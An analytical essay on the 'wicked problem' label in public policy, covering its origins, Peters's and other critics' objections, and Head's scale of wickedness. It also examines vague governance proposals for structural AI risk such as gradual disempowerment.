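# The "wicked problem" label and vague proposals on structural AI risk

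## Wicked problems, polycentric governance, muddling through and structural AI risk

Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a problem is "wicked" and therefore needs "adaptive, polycentric governance". In the study of public policy, a wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed definition, no definitive solution and no ultimate test of a solution. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the term its standard meaning in 1973. "Polycentric" means that several independent bodies share the work of governing, and "adaptive" means that they change their rules as they learn. Writers apply these terms mainly to harms that AI may cause by changing economies, states and cultures, rather than through a single malfunction or one criminal's misuse.

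A minister could not tell from the sentence whether to draft a law, fund an agency or leave things alone. A critic could not check it five years later either, because it would fit almost any arrangement in which several bodies had occasionally revised their rules. The sentence may still be true, but it is close to unfalsifiable advice, meaning a recommendation that no later observation could show to have been wrong. Public policy scholars have complained for a decade that people stretch the "wicked problem" label to cover almost any difficult issue, and that dispute now extends to its use in AI governance. The people who introduced the terms meant something more definite by them.

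### Where "wicked problem" came from

The first printed definition of the term is in Churchman (1967), *Wicked Problems*, a two-page guest editorial for *Management Science*. It reports a seminar at which Rittel had proposed the name for a class of social problems. These problems are poorly formulated, the information about them is confusing, and they involve many clients and decision makers whose values conflict. Their effects on the wider system are also confusing, and a proposed solution often turns out worse than the symptoms. The class had no clear boundary even then. Rittel did not tell the seminar how many problems belonged to it, and Churchman joked that the only ones outside it seemed to be in the "arena of play", where he put nursery school and academia.

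Churchman himself was criticising operations research, the use of mathematical models to improve decisions in business and government. He wrote that its practitioners find a rational solution to one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. In his metaphor, this tames only the growl, so the problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites. He proposed the moral principle that whoever tames part of a wicked problem but not the whole does wrong, and admitted that it would look ridiculous to colleagues whose teachers had told them to tackle only what was feasible. Analysts can tell the manager what the model leaves out, but Churchman thought this a weak defence. Even with that caveat, a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control.

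In 1967, Churchman used the word "wicked" to criticize experts who claimed too much, and he expected them to say which part of a problem they had not tamed. His complaint doesn't apply to someone who calls a problem wicked today and recommends adaptive governance in general, but only because that person doesn't claim to have tamed any part of the problem.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, directed the complaint at the whole profession of social planning. By "wicked" they meant tricky or vicious, not morally bad. They argued against the idea that planners could treat a society as engineers treat a machine. Levine, in *can AI solve "wicked problems"?*, quotes their description of the ideal planning system of the day, a continuous loop that would search out goals, forecast changes, invent strategies, simulate the results, monitor the public and correct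 errors. Rittel and Webber called such a system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable. Levine remarks that many people now imagine AI works this way, or soon will.

### The ten properties, and tame problems

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. In plain words they are:

1. Nobody can state the problem once and for all.
2. There is no point at which the work is finished.
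3. Solutions are good or bad, and never true or false.
4. No test, immediate or ultimate, settles whether a solution worked.
5. Every attempt has lasting consequences, so planners cannot learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Every problem is essentially unique.
8. Every problem is a symptom of some other problem.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
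10. The planner has no right to be wrong, because other people live with the results.

A tame problem, by contrast, has a clear definition and a solution that people can check. Finding checkmate in four moves is an example. Tame problems can still be hard. A mathematical conjecture may go unproven for a century and still be tame, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

Levine finds three sources of difficulty in the ten properties of wicked problems. The first is knowledge. A school system, for example, has so many features and links to the rest of society that ordinary scientific methods work poorly on it. The second is moral choice, since people in a policy debate are arguing about what should happen. The third is responsibility and legitimacy, meaning who has the standing to decide. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better data or models might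 ease the first difficulty, but a dispute over values can persist however much data people have.

Two of the properties are also hard to reconcile with the advice that people now attach to the label. Under property 5, planners cannot learn by trial and error. Adaptive governance consists largely of trial and error, so anyone who recommends it because a problem is wicked needs to explain why it would suit such a problem. Perhaps small steps do less irreversible damage than large ones, but then somebody has to show that small, reversible steps are available in the case at hand. Under property 10, Rittel and Webber's planner is responsible for what happens, whereas people who say only "this needs polycentric governance" don't identify a planner or anyone else who would be responsible.

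### Polycentric governance and muddling through

Polycentric governance is governance by several decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another under some shared rules. The idea comes from *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, a 1961 article by Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren about American cities. Reformers saw the jumble of counties, cities and special districts around a large city as a disease, and wanted to merge them under one dominant centre, a model nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that the jumble might already work as a system, to the extent that its units competed, made contracts with one another or took their conflicts to a mediator. Whether the units did so was a factual question to settle case by case, and the three declined to judge in advance whether many centres do better than one. For this reason, McGinnis,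 a later scholar in the same tradition, proposes leaving orderly outcomes out of the formal definition. Recent writing on AI can be less careful. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems far more capable than people could hold authority over them, describes polycentric structures as the strongest structural protection against correlated failure, in which many parts fail together. That may be right, but the 1961 article's approach would require checking how the particular centres behave first.

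Muddling through, also called incrementalism, is Charles Lindblom's name for making policy by small comparisons and successive adjustments. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator setting policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the administrator would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then outline every possible policy, including the abolition of all markets or of all controls, and work out which achieves the most. The alternative is to take one fairly simple goal, such as level prices, add a few complications and ignore most other values. Administrators who work this way look mainly at policies that differ a little from those already in force, as the Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains. According to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*,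 a teaching outline of the article, their test of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they do not agree on its purpose. Such agreement can be observed, but analysts may agree on a policy that then fails.

### Structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment

None of these writers had AI in mind. Their work bears on AI risk because of an argument by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who criticised the usual division of AI risk into misuse and accidents in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In misuse, a person uses a system unethically, for instance to make faked videos. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and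 Dafoe pointed to cases where changing one agent's behaviour would do little to change the risk. They compared these cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, its interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that few had wanted. The railways themselves worked as their builders intended. An AI counterpart might be tools that let one state track another's missiles and submarines well enough to destroy them in a first strike. The threatened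 state would then have reason to escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to nuclear war even if no AI system fired a weapon.

Structure also affects how people build AI. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They did so partly because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and partly because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The example supports the structural view, since better sensors alone would not have removed the pressure. It also shows the limits of the phrase "no single culprit", because particular people made the decision and a regulator could have forbidden it.

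Gradual disempowerment, the most ambitious version of the structural idea, is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that these systems serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when nobody is trying to steer. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money stops flowing to workers, and what the economy produces depends less and less on what people want.

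Kulveit and colleagues then apply the argument to one system after another. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Firms and students who expect a skill to be automated stop investing in it, which speeds up its automation. Those who resist these pressures lose ground to those who give in. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power or betraying anyone. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think that this could lead to human extinction. They offer some proposals, but emphasise that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

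Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path might branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on any one system spills over into the others, so a state trying to protect jobs would find companies working to change the state. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but it does not show that resistance would usually lose, and on that point Jedlička's objection stands. Both sides are arguing about causal steps, which shows that a writer can be specific about a structural risk.

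It is still easy to see why writers describe structural AI risk in the language of complexity, because it looks like a good match for the ten properties of wicked problems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by type, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent or defining event responsible. The same paper says the risk is difficult to prevent at its source, because the source is AI that is good at many tasks, and people want that. The change is also slow, and ordinary statistics may not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly and looks healthy while human influence over it declines. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI that serves the planet as well as people, explicitly connects AI to wicked problems and lists mechanisms by which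 it fails in "wicked systems". One is "risk amplification", which the paper says makes harms scale, but this explains little because it comes close to restating the result as its cause.

Specific groups can be responsible for a risk even when its causes are diffuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in repeated rounds, with 272 participants. They attributed much of the risks' persistence to structural dynamics, such as economies of scale in computing power and feedback between commercial and political power, which safeguards inside a model cannot resolve. They still named the developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" as most responsible. The study could not establish how best to hold either group to account, and "governance actors" is too broad a category for anyone to instruct. Zwetsloot and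 Dafoe were more specific about what collective rules require. The parties have to define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on what is off limits, have technology that can detect violations, and have enough political power to make the threat of punishment believable. A wicked problem does not meet the first requirement, so anyone who calls structural AI risk wicked and also recommends international rules for it needs to explain how the parties would agree on enough of a definition to start.

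### Three questions

Three questions distinguish usable advice from advice that only describes a difficulty, and they apply to every proposal discussed below.

- **Who acts?** The actor is the named body that would carry out the proposal, and that has the authority to do so or could receive it.
- **By what mechanism?** The mechanism is the chain of causal steps by which the actor's action is supposed to reduce the risk.
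- **How would anyone know it worked?** The success test is an observation, fixed in advance, that would show the proposal to be working or failing.

A proposal can answer all three questions without offering a complete solution or putting a single authority in charge, as a case in Ostrom and colleagues' article shows. Smog in southern California had many sources. Pasadena suffered badly from it but could not control it alone, because the polluted air spread far beyond the city's limits, and no other city in the region was large enough either. The actors were therefore new air pollution control districts, which the counties of the Los Angeles area set up. The mechanism was a larger territory, since a body can regulate only the sources of smog that lie inside its boundaries. For a test, the article suggests an index of pollutants in air samples. The counties turned out to be too small as well,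 and the state of California took over a growing share of the work.

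## The case that the label has been stretched until it explains little

Critics of the "wicked problem" label think scholars have applied it to so many problems that readers no longer learn much about any of them from it. The counties around Los Angeles, for example, set up their air pollution control districts before anyone had used the term in print, and it is hard to see what it would have added. The critics think most cases are like this one.

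### What it means to stretch a concept

The critics take their main idea from Giovanni Sartori, an Italian political scientist who in 1970 described a trade-off between how informative a concept is and how many cases it covers. The more properties a thing must have to fall under a concept, the fewer things qualify. If "democracy" means any state that holds elections, it covers most countries. If it also requires independent courts, a free press and peaceful changes of government, it covers far fewer, but a reader who hears that a country is a democracy learns more about it.

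Sartori accepted applying a concept to more cases if the scholar openly shortened its list of defining properties. He called it "concept stretching" when people keep applying the word to new cases without shortening the list, until the word no longer distinguishes anything. Meanwhile, readers credit the new cases with properties they lack. If someone calls traffic congestion a wicked problem because people disagree about its causes, a reader who knows Rittel and Webber's list will infer that nobody can test a remedy or take it back. But a city can try a congestion charge for six months, count the cars and drop it.

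Some concepts don't depend on a strict list of required features. In 1993, the American political scientists David Collier and James Mahon argued that scholars could also use categories based on "family resemblance", an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Members of such a category resemble one another, as cousins might, even if no single feature is common to them all. On this reading, a problem is wicked if it has enough of the ten properties, whichever they are. Collier and Mahon also described "radial" categories, where scholars start from a central case and include others that share some of its features.

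The looser reading avoids the objection that almost nothing fits the label, but it makes the label less informative. Ten properties, each present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways. Under the strict reading, only one combination qualifies as wicked. If five of the ten properties are enough, 638 combinations qualify, and two wicked problems could have no properties in common. Real problems are not spread evenly across the combinations, since some of the properties tend to occur together. Still, someone who knew only that two problems were wicked could not infer that the same remedy would suit both.

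### Peters's three arguments

B. Guy Peters, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, applied Sartori's standard to wicked problems in 2017. He thought the term had become an academic fad. He first argued that few problems facing governments meet the full definition. If a wicked problem must have all ten properties, even severe difficulty is not enough to make a problem wicked.

Peters admitted that he had stretched the term himself when he wrote about food policy as a wicked problem in 2014. One of the ten properties is that nobody can state the problem definitively. Peters thought the question in food policy was clear enough, namely how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population. Some people think genetically modified crops are unsafe and others think they are necessary, but they are arguing about the same question. Another property is that solutions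 are good or bad, not true or false. Peters replied that food policy does have a true solution, which is that people have enough to eat.

The example is weaker than it looks. Peters described the problem as growing enough food and the solution as people having enough to eat, but shops can be full while some people cannot afford the food. A ministry of agriculture might prefer one description and a ministry of welfare the other, and they would choose different policies, which is close to what Rittel and Webber meant. Almost any problem also looks well defined if stated generally enough. "How can everyone have enough money to live on?" is as clear as the question about food, yet Peters gave poverty as a standard case of competing explanations that lead to conflicting policies.

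Peters saw part of this difficulty. He conceded that others might deny that any solution was fully true, pointing to the conflict between quantity and quality or to disputes over modified crops and local production. He wrote that the underlying trouble is the lack of coding rules for the ten properties, meaning written instructions that lead two people who examine the same case to record the same answer. Without such rules, two scholars can disagree about whether a problem has "no definitive formulation" even though neither has made a mistake.

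This is probably Peters's most damaging point, but it also weakens his own first argument. If nobody has rules for detecting the properties, neither Peters nor his opponents can show whether food policy has a given property. Stanton and Oliver (2025), in *Public Managers and Wicked Problems of Advancing Social Equity*, studied efforts by American public agencies to advance social equity and concluded that all ten properties closely fit the managers' dilemmas. Their conclusion is at odds with Peters's claim that few problems are wicked but doesn't strictly contradict it, since he allowed that a few truly wicked problems might exist. No agreed procedure would settle who is right about social equity. The claim that nobody can tell how many problems are wicked therefore looks stronger than the claim that few are.

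Peters also argued that ordinary policy problems share many of the ten properties. Most public programmes have unintended effects, and most policy problems have no definitive solution. Engineers know how to build a road, for example, but a new road may not cure congestion, because traffic tends to expand to fill it. Governments usually improve matters somewhat and then adjust. If the properties turn up nearly everywhere, finding one or two of them in a problem is no reason to put it in a special class.

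He also offered an explanation for the label's spread. Writers often call a problem wicked because many groups have a stake in it, although that is not one of the ten properties. Over the same period, governments in industrialised democracies increasingly made policy through networks of agencies, firms and associations. Decisions become harder to reach as more participants gain rights in the process. Problems may therefore seem more wicked because governments changed how they handle them, even though the problems themselves changed little.

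Peters's third argument was that people who call a problem wicked tend to assume that governments must solve it, that the right policy would solve it, and that this will take forceful central action. He thought Rittel and Webber had not intended the label to imply this. A government that accepts these assumptions sets itself a target it cannot reach and may lose public trust when it falls short. Peters suspected that the prominence of climate change had encouraged the preference for central action. Climate change is also the main example of a "super wicked" problem, a later category for problems where time is running out, central authority is weak or missing, the people who cause the problem are also trying to solve it, and policy discounts the future too heavily.

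The academic literature gives this argument only partial support. *Studying Wicked Problems Forty Years On* (Danken, Dribbisch and Lange, 2016) coded the content of 105 peer-reviewed articles from 1991 to August 2014. In 37% of them, scholars argued that wicked problems cannot be solved, and in 6% that they can. The most common recommendation, which appeared in 58% of the articles, was collaboration across organisational boundaries. Ministers and campaigners may well make the demand for central command that Peters described, but most of the scholars in this sample did not. Other critics worry about the opposite, that the label discourages governments from trying at all, but that claim needs separate evidence.

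### What surveys of experts can show

Peters also added questions to the 2015 expert survey of the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg to find out whether people who study government see these problems as wicked. Respondents rated how wicked, or at least how difficult to manage, environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general were. The ratings were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Environmental problems scored no higher than social policy problems, even though writers on the subject usually treat climate change as the perfect example of a wicked problem. Respondents in North America and Europe gave slightly higher ratings, but the differences between regions were not significant.

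Peters called this work extremely preliminary, and it is weak evidence for his case. A rating of 4.5 is just above the middle of the scale, and that average could come from most experts answering near the middle or from a split between high and low ratings. The wording also allowed people to rate difficulty alone, so we can infer little about the ten properties from their answers.

Comparing environmental with social policy is also the wrong way to test Rittel and Webber's theory. Their own examples included public welfare, health and education, as Danken and colleagues point out, so they would have expected social policy to score as high as environmental policy. A better test would compare either one with a problem that is tame by their definition, such as drawing up a railway timetable. Peters proposed an improved survey that would ask about more mundane matters, such as higher education,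 and define "wicked problem" for only half of the respondents. If that half gave lower ratings, the other half had probably been rating difficulty.

In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who saw few, if any, policy problems as having all the attributes of wicked problems. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept does not seem useful for sorting problems strictly into wicked and other kinds. But they argued that knowing which of the attributes a problem has can still help people understand it and design a response.

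This result fits the first of Peters's 2017 arguments better than the pilot did, but it partly follows from requiring ten properties at once. If experts saw each property in 80% of all policy problems, and the properties occurred independently, only about 11% of problems would have all ten. The real share would be higher because the properties tend to occur together, but any list of ten conditions will exclude most candidates. A nearly empty class may therefore mean that wicked problems are rare, or equally that the list was never a good test of which problems are wicked.

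Surveys like this are good evidence of how people use a word. If specialists in government do not separate wicked problems from other hard ones, the label is not helping them sort problems, whatever Rittel and Webber intended. But expert opinion cannot establish that a problem lacks a final solution or that its effects are irreversible, since the experts could all be wrong. A survey also cannot replace coding rules, because experts who tick "no stopping rule" may each interpret the phrase differently.

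### How scholars use the term

The term "wicked problem" is common. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos (2025) report in their Swedish-language critique, *De lömska lömska problemen* ("The wicked, wicked problems"), that a Google Scholar search gives about 2,000 articles with the term in the title and more than 90,000 that use it in the text. Most of the growth is recent. Lönngren and van Poeck (2021), in *Wicked problems: a mapping review of the literature*, searched the Scopus database and found fewer than ten papers a year up to 2001 but more than 200 in 2017. By March 2025, the Web of Science index held 1,250 English-language records for the phrase, but only 281 were research articles that treated it as a central concept in public policy or governance.

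Popularity does not make a concept less useful. Physicists use the word "energy" far more often, and it has kept its meaning. The counts matter only if people mean different things by "wicked problem" or apply it to everything they study.

In the 105 articles that Danken and colleagues reviewed, scholars named about a hundred examples of wicked problems, in 13 fields from forestry to business management, but only 12 examples of tame ones. Environmental resource management came up in 41% of the articles, security and defence in 22%, and health in 21%. Climate change alone accounted for 19%. The tame problems include training an army, negotiating wages, building nuclear power plants and timetabling the railways. They also include enacting a policy to eliminate terrorism, although terrorism itself is a common example of a wicked problem.

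The imbalance partly reflects how the three researchers chose their articles. People who write about wicked problems will give examples of them, and scholars with a tame problem have no reason to mention the term. The oddity of the tame list is harder to explain. Railway timetabling is tame if the task is to stop trains from colliding. But in the account of the First World War that Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew on, interlocking railway timetables helped push Europe into war. Whether timetabling is tame seems to depend on how much of its context the observer counts as part of the problem.

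Danken and colleagues also looked for a common core of meaning, drawing themes from the articles themselves instead of using a fixed list. The three most common were whether anyone can resolve the problem (77% of articles), the involvement of many actors (73%) and the difficulty of defining the problem (57%). Rittel and Webber's 1973 list does not include the involvement of many actors, usually with conflicting values. Churchman's report of the 1967 seminar does, so scholars have in a sense returned to the older version. But an author who cites the 1973 list and then argues from the number of stakeholders has changed the definition without saying so.

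The three researchers suggest that scholars openly reduce the definition to these core properties. Sartori would have approved of the openness, but by his own trade-off, a shorter list of properties covers more problems. It is hard to name an important public issue that does not involve many actors with different values, resist final solution and provoke argument about what is wrong. The proposal would make the term clearer but probably less informative.

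Lönngren and van Poeck closely read 55 papers to study how authors use the concept. They selected these from a set of 201 abstracts, favoring papers that are cited often or that discuss the concept directly. Thirty-two of the papers applied the concept consistently throughout. Thirteen applied it only in part, for instance by describing it in the introduction and never mentioning it again. In seven its role was merely implied, and three used "wicked" as an ordinary adjective. Because of how the papers were selected, consistent use is probably rarer in the literature as a whole.

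In the same 55 papers, 116 other terms appeared alongside "wicked problem", often as synonyms. Only six of them, including "intractable problems", "complex problems" and "messes", appeared in more than two papers. Lönngren and van Poeck remark that if a wicked problem is the same as all 116 of these things, it is relevant to ask what is not a wicked problem. The count may exaggerate the confusion, since many of the terms share the word "complex" and some are probably stylistic variation. Still, an author who uses "wicked" and "complex" interchangeably cannot also claim that "wicked" means something more.

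In 54 of the 55 papers, authors used the concept to attack an established approach to some problem, support an alternative, or both. That is legitimate, and Rittel and Webber did it too, but the range of alternatives should worry a reader. Different authors concluded that wicked problems call for knowledge management, collective intelligence, narrative inquiry, or laws that would restrain future majorities from weakening climate policy. A label for a type of problem is useful partly because it rules out some solutions, as a medical diagnosis rules out some treatments. Lönngren and van Poeck suspect that in some papers the author had already chosen a solution and added the label afterwards.

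### Whether wicked problems are a separate class at all

Peters wanted scholars to use the category more strictly, but the policy scholars Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe want them to give it up. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2019), they reject the idea on philosophical and practical grounds, and argue that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems before 1973. They mainly object to the assumption that wicked and tame problems differ in kind, with social problems being wicked and those of natural science tame. They grant that Rittel and Webber's article had value as a political intervention, because it made planners who thought like engineers reconsider their methods, but think it was never a sound basis for a research programme.

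In 1973, the same year that Rittel and Webber wrote about wicked problems, the American social scientist Herbert Simon wrote about "ill-structured" ones. Simon thought that most problems start out ill-structured. Specialists then spend years breaking them into parts and agreeing on constraints, until a student can solve them as an exercise. On this view, a tame problem is one on which people have already done that work. The odd examples given of tame problems support him. Negotiating wages, for instance, looks tame because the institutions for it already exist, as Danken and colleagues observe. Where there are no such institutions, wage disputes can bring a country to a standstill.

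The division between social and scientific problems also fails because scientific problems can be wicked. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head examined three disputes in which scientific knowledge is central: climate change, genetically modified foods and fracking. They argue that any policy problem can develop wicked tendencies, even one that seems mainly technical. Head is the leading advocate of reforming the concept, but on this point he agrees with those who want to abolish it.

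If wicked problems are not a special class, something else has to explain why some issues are so much harder to settle than others. Hoppe and Turnbull's later paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*, starts from the idea that a problem is a gap between how things are and how somebody thinks they ought to be. A problem therefore always depends partly on someone's judgment. Problems fall into four types, depending on whether people are certain about the facts and whether they agree about values. A problem with both certainty and agreement is structured, and one with neither is unstructured. Road deaths might be an example of shared values with uncertain facts, since everybody wants fewer of them but may not know which measures work. Assisted dying is closer to the reverse, because the main dispute is about whether the law should allow it.

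Facts and values are only half of their account. The other half is political distance, which is roughly the gap between the people whose cooperation or support a decision requires. Hoppe and Turnbull borrow terms for two activities in any policy process. "Puzzling" is the effort to understand the problem, and "powering" is the effort to assemble enough support to act on it. Parties can bargain and compromise across the distance between them, or a stronger party can impose its own definition of the problem. They do not need to agree in the end, only to gather enough support for one course of action.

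Political distance has clear advantages over wickedness as a variable. It can rise and fall, so it can explain why people treat an issue as settled for decades and then fight over it after a surprise or a shift in power. It also requires the analyst to say which parties are far apart, which calling a problem wicked does not. That takes the analyst some way towards naming an actor.

The alternative has its own weaknesses. Hoppe and Turnbull treat political distance as a scale from zero to very high, but an analyst would still need rules for placing two ministries or two governments on it, so Peters's complaint about coding rules applies here too. Analysts might base such rules on votes, party programmes and records of negotiation. Distance between people also probably does not account for everything on Rittel and Webber's list. Agreement between the parties would not bring back an extinct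 species or let a government run its national economy twice to compare two policies. Some of what people call wickedness seems to come from the world rather than from how people define the problem.

Other scholars keep the idea of wickedness but don't treat it as a property of the problem alone. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, trace the planners' dilemmas to the institutions in which planners work. Sweeting (2024), in *Tame Problems, Wicked Possibilities*, argues that "wicked" and "tame" describe how the possibilities open to people multiply or narrow as they respond to a situation, rather than the problems themselves. If either view is right, the same problem might be wicked for one institution and manageable for another, so a writer who calls a problem wicked would have to say for which institution.

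### All social problems or almost none

Arrhenius and Roussos combine these complaints into a dilemma: the definition covers every social problem if read generously, and almost none if read strictly, as Peters read it. To them, five of the ten properties, including the lack of a definitive statement and of an ultimate test, seem to hold for any public policy issue. They ask why anyone would call social problems wicked if all of them are. Rittel and Webber did not make clear whether a problem needs all ten properties or only some, so both readings remain possible, and people can think they agree or disagree when they are only using the word differently.

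Rittel and Webber may have meant their ten statements as arguments against the belief that planning could be wholly rational, and later readers then took them for the identifying marks of a type of problem. The Dutch scholar Catrien Termeer and her colleagues suggested this explanation, and Arrhenius and Roussos repeat it. Arguments against a belief can overlap, vary in strength and apply to different cases without harming the conclusion, but these same features are flaws in criteria for classifying problems.

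Arrhenius and Roussos then go through the list and find that many of the statements are either true of almost everything or false. Analysts do stop when time or money runs out, as Rittel and Webber said, but this is also true of trivial problems. A policy's consequences do spread without limit, so nobody can add them all up. Philosophers call this the problem of cluelessness, and it arises for every action, including small private ones. Rittel and Webber gave no reason why it should affect only some kinds of problems.

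Arrhenius and Roussos think other statements on the list are too pessimistic. Rittel and Webber wrote that nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Arrhenius and Roussos reply that engineers can correct a badly built motorway. They grant that every motorway is unique, but say that every patient is too, and medicine still makes progress because patients are alike in many respects. They also think that Rittel and Webber misjudged science, because natural scientists face badly defined problems too, and social scientists can now test policies with methods that planners lacked in 1973. Their main example is the work of Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to relieve poverty.

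The reply works well for policies that researchers can test in field experiments, and less well for others. In a field experiment, researchers give a programme to some villages or schools, withhold it from others and compare the results, which requires many similar units that do not affect one another much. A country has one constitution and one central bank, and the world has one balance of military power. Economists can sometimes compare countries, but the comparison is looser and the countries influence one another. Arrhenius and Roussos acknowledge that trial results are difficult to apply to a new population. Their argument shows that Rittel and Webber were wrong to rule out trial and error for social policy in general, but not that it is possible for changes to a whole economy or state, which are the changes that writers on structural AI risk worry about.

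Scholars have tried to repair the definition, usually by replacing the ten properties with two or three, and many of these versions have several hundred citations each. Arrhenius and Roussos see this as part of the trouble, because a reader told that something is wicked must now find out which version the author meant, and tracing the citations often leads back to the 1973 list anyway. *The wicked, wicked problems*, the Institute for Futures Studies' English summary of their article, concludes that "wicked" is "nothing more than a dramatic label". That goes further than the evidence requires, because a new definition could still succeed if scholars adopted it widely and gave it coding rules. So far, though, the new definitions have mostly added more meanings.

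Even the critics leave part of the concept intact, because several of the individual properties are definite claims when a writer asserts them one at a time. Arrhenius and Roussos list the social consequences of AI among the subjects where the term now appears, and gradual disempowerment is a good candidate for being described one property at a time. A writer might say that people who had lost their influence over the state could not get it back. Historians could test this claim about reversibility by looking for cases where groups did regain such influence, and if the claim survived, it would be a reason to act early. Another writer might say that people disagree about what counts as losing influence. The first task would then be to choose some measures, such as the share of income that goes to workers, and acting before that might even be a mistake. "Gradual disempowerment is a wicked problem"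 could mean either of these things, and anyone deciding what to do next would need to know which.

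## The case for keeping the idea and measuring wickedness by degree

Brian Head, a professor of public policy at the University of Queensland, accepts much of this criticism but wants scholars to keep the concept. In *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2022), he calls for more precise use of the term and treats wickedness as a matter of degree. Peters, who had called the term a fad, endorsed the book, and in 2017 he had himself suggested that scholars might consider degrees and types of wickedness. Critics and reformers disagree mainly about whether a scale would be any clearer than the category it replaces.

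### From two boxes to a scale

Rittel and Webber sorted problems into wicked and tame. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, proposed a finer classification. A 2021 summary of their article by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), also titled *Wicked and less wicked problems*, gives their objections to the two-way split. People who see an issue as one intractable mass do not know where to begin. They tend to think a big problem needs a big, fast response, which leaves little time for small measures to work, and they count anything short of transformation as failure. Treating all wicked problems as equally wicked also makes the same remedy seem to suit them all.

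Head had already sketched a scale some years earlier in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2008), an article with the same title as his later book. It rates issues as low, moderate or high on three dimensions. Complexity is how many parts an issue has and how much they depend on one another. Uncertainty covers the risks and the consequences of acting, and divergence is how far people differ in their values and aims. A wicked problem scores high on all three. Economists who model a regional economy face plenty of complexity and cannot estimate everything precisely, but that alone does not make their problem wicked. Uncertainty can even bring people together. For example, fear of a foreign attack may create wide support for strong central action, even when an attack is unlikely.

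Under Sartori's trade-off, cutting the list from ten properties to three should make more problems count as wicked. Head narrows the category again by requiring a high score on every dimension, which only one of the 27 possible combinations of scores meets. His version is therefore more selective than the short list that Danken and colleagues drew from the literature, provided that "high" has a fixed meaning.

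A scale also weakens Peters's objection that the ten properties turn up almost everywhere, because something found everywhere can still be worth measuring, as temperature is. Newman and Head find wicked tendencies even in scientific disputes such as the one over fracking, but they can still ask how strong those tendencies are. They conclude that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve wicked problems. According to Head, they think the strength of the tendencies depends partly on how the people involved see the issue and how well they can cooperate. So the same subject can be much harder to handle in one country than in another, as gun violence is in the United States compared with Canada or Australia.

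### Nine types of problem

Alford and Head classify problems on a grid. The rows sort problems by whether decision-makers know what is wrong and what would fix it, and the columns sort them by the people involved. In the easiest column, these people are willing to cooperate, or at least to avoid conflict. In the middle column, each of them holds part of the relevant knowledge, so a ministry has to spend time collecting it. In the hardest column, their values and interests conflict.

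Head links the rows to advice from Ronald Heifetz of the Harvard Kennedy School. Where people agree on both the problem and the solution, Heifetz would leave the work to managers and experts. Where they agree only on the problem, a wider group should look for provisional solutions and revise them as it learns. If both are uncertain, he recommends continuous discussion and relying heavily on feedback. The cell names below come from Head's book, and the actions combine Heifetz's advice with the difficulty each column describes.

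| | People cooperate or avoid conflict | Each party holds part of the knowledge | Values and interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem and solution known** | Tame: let managers and experts carry out the solution | Communicatively complex: collect what each party knows, then carry it out | Politically complex: bargain over who bears the costs |
| **Problem known, solution not known** | Analytically complex: research and test remedies | Complex: test remedies together with the parties who hold the knowledge | Wicked: negotiate a provisional remedy and revise it |
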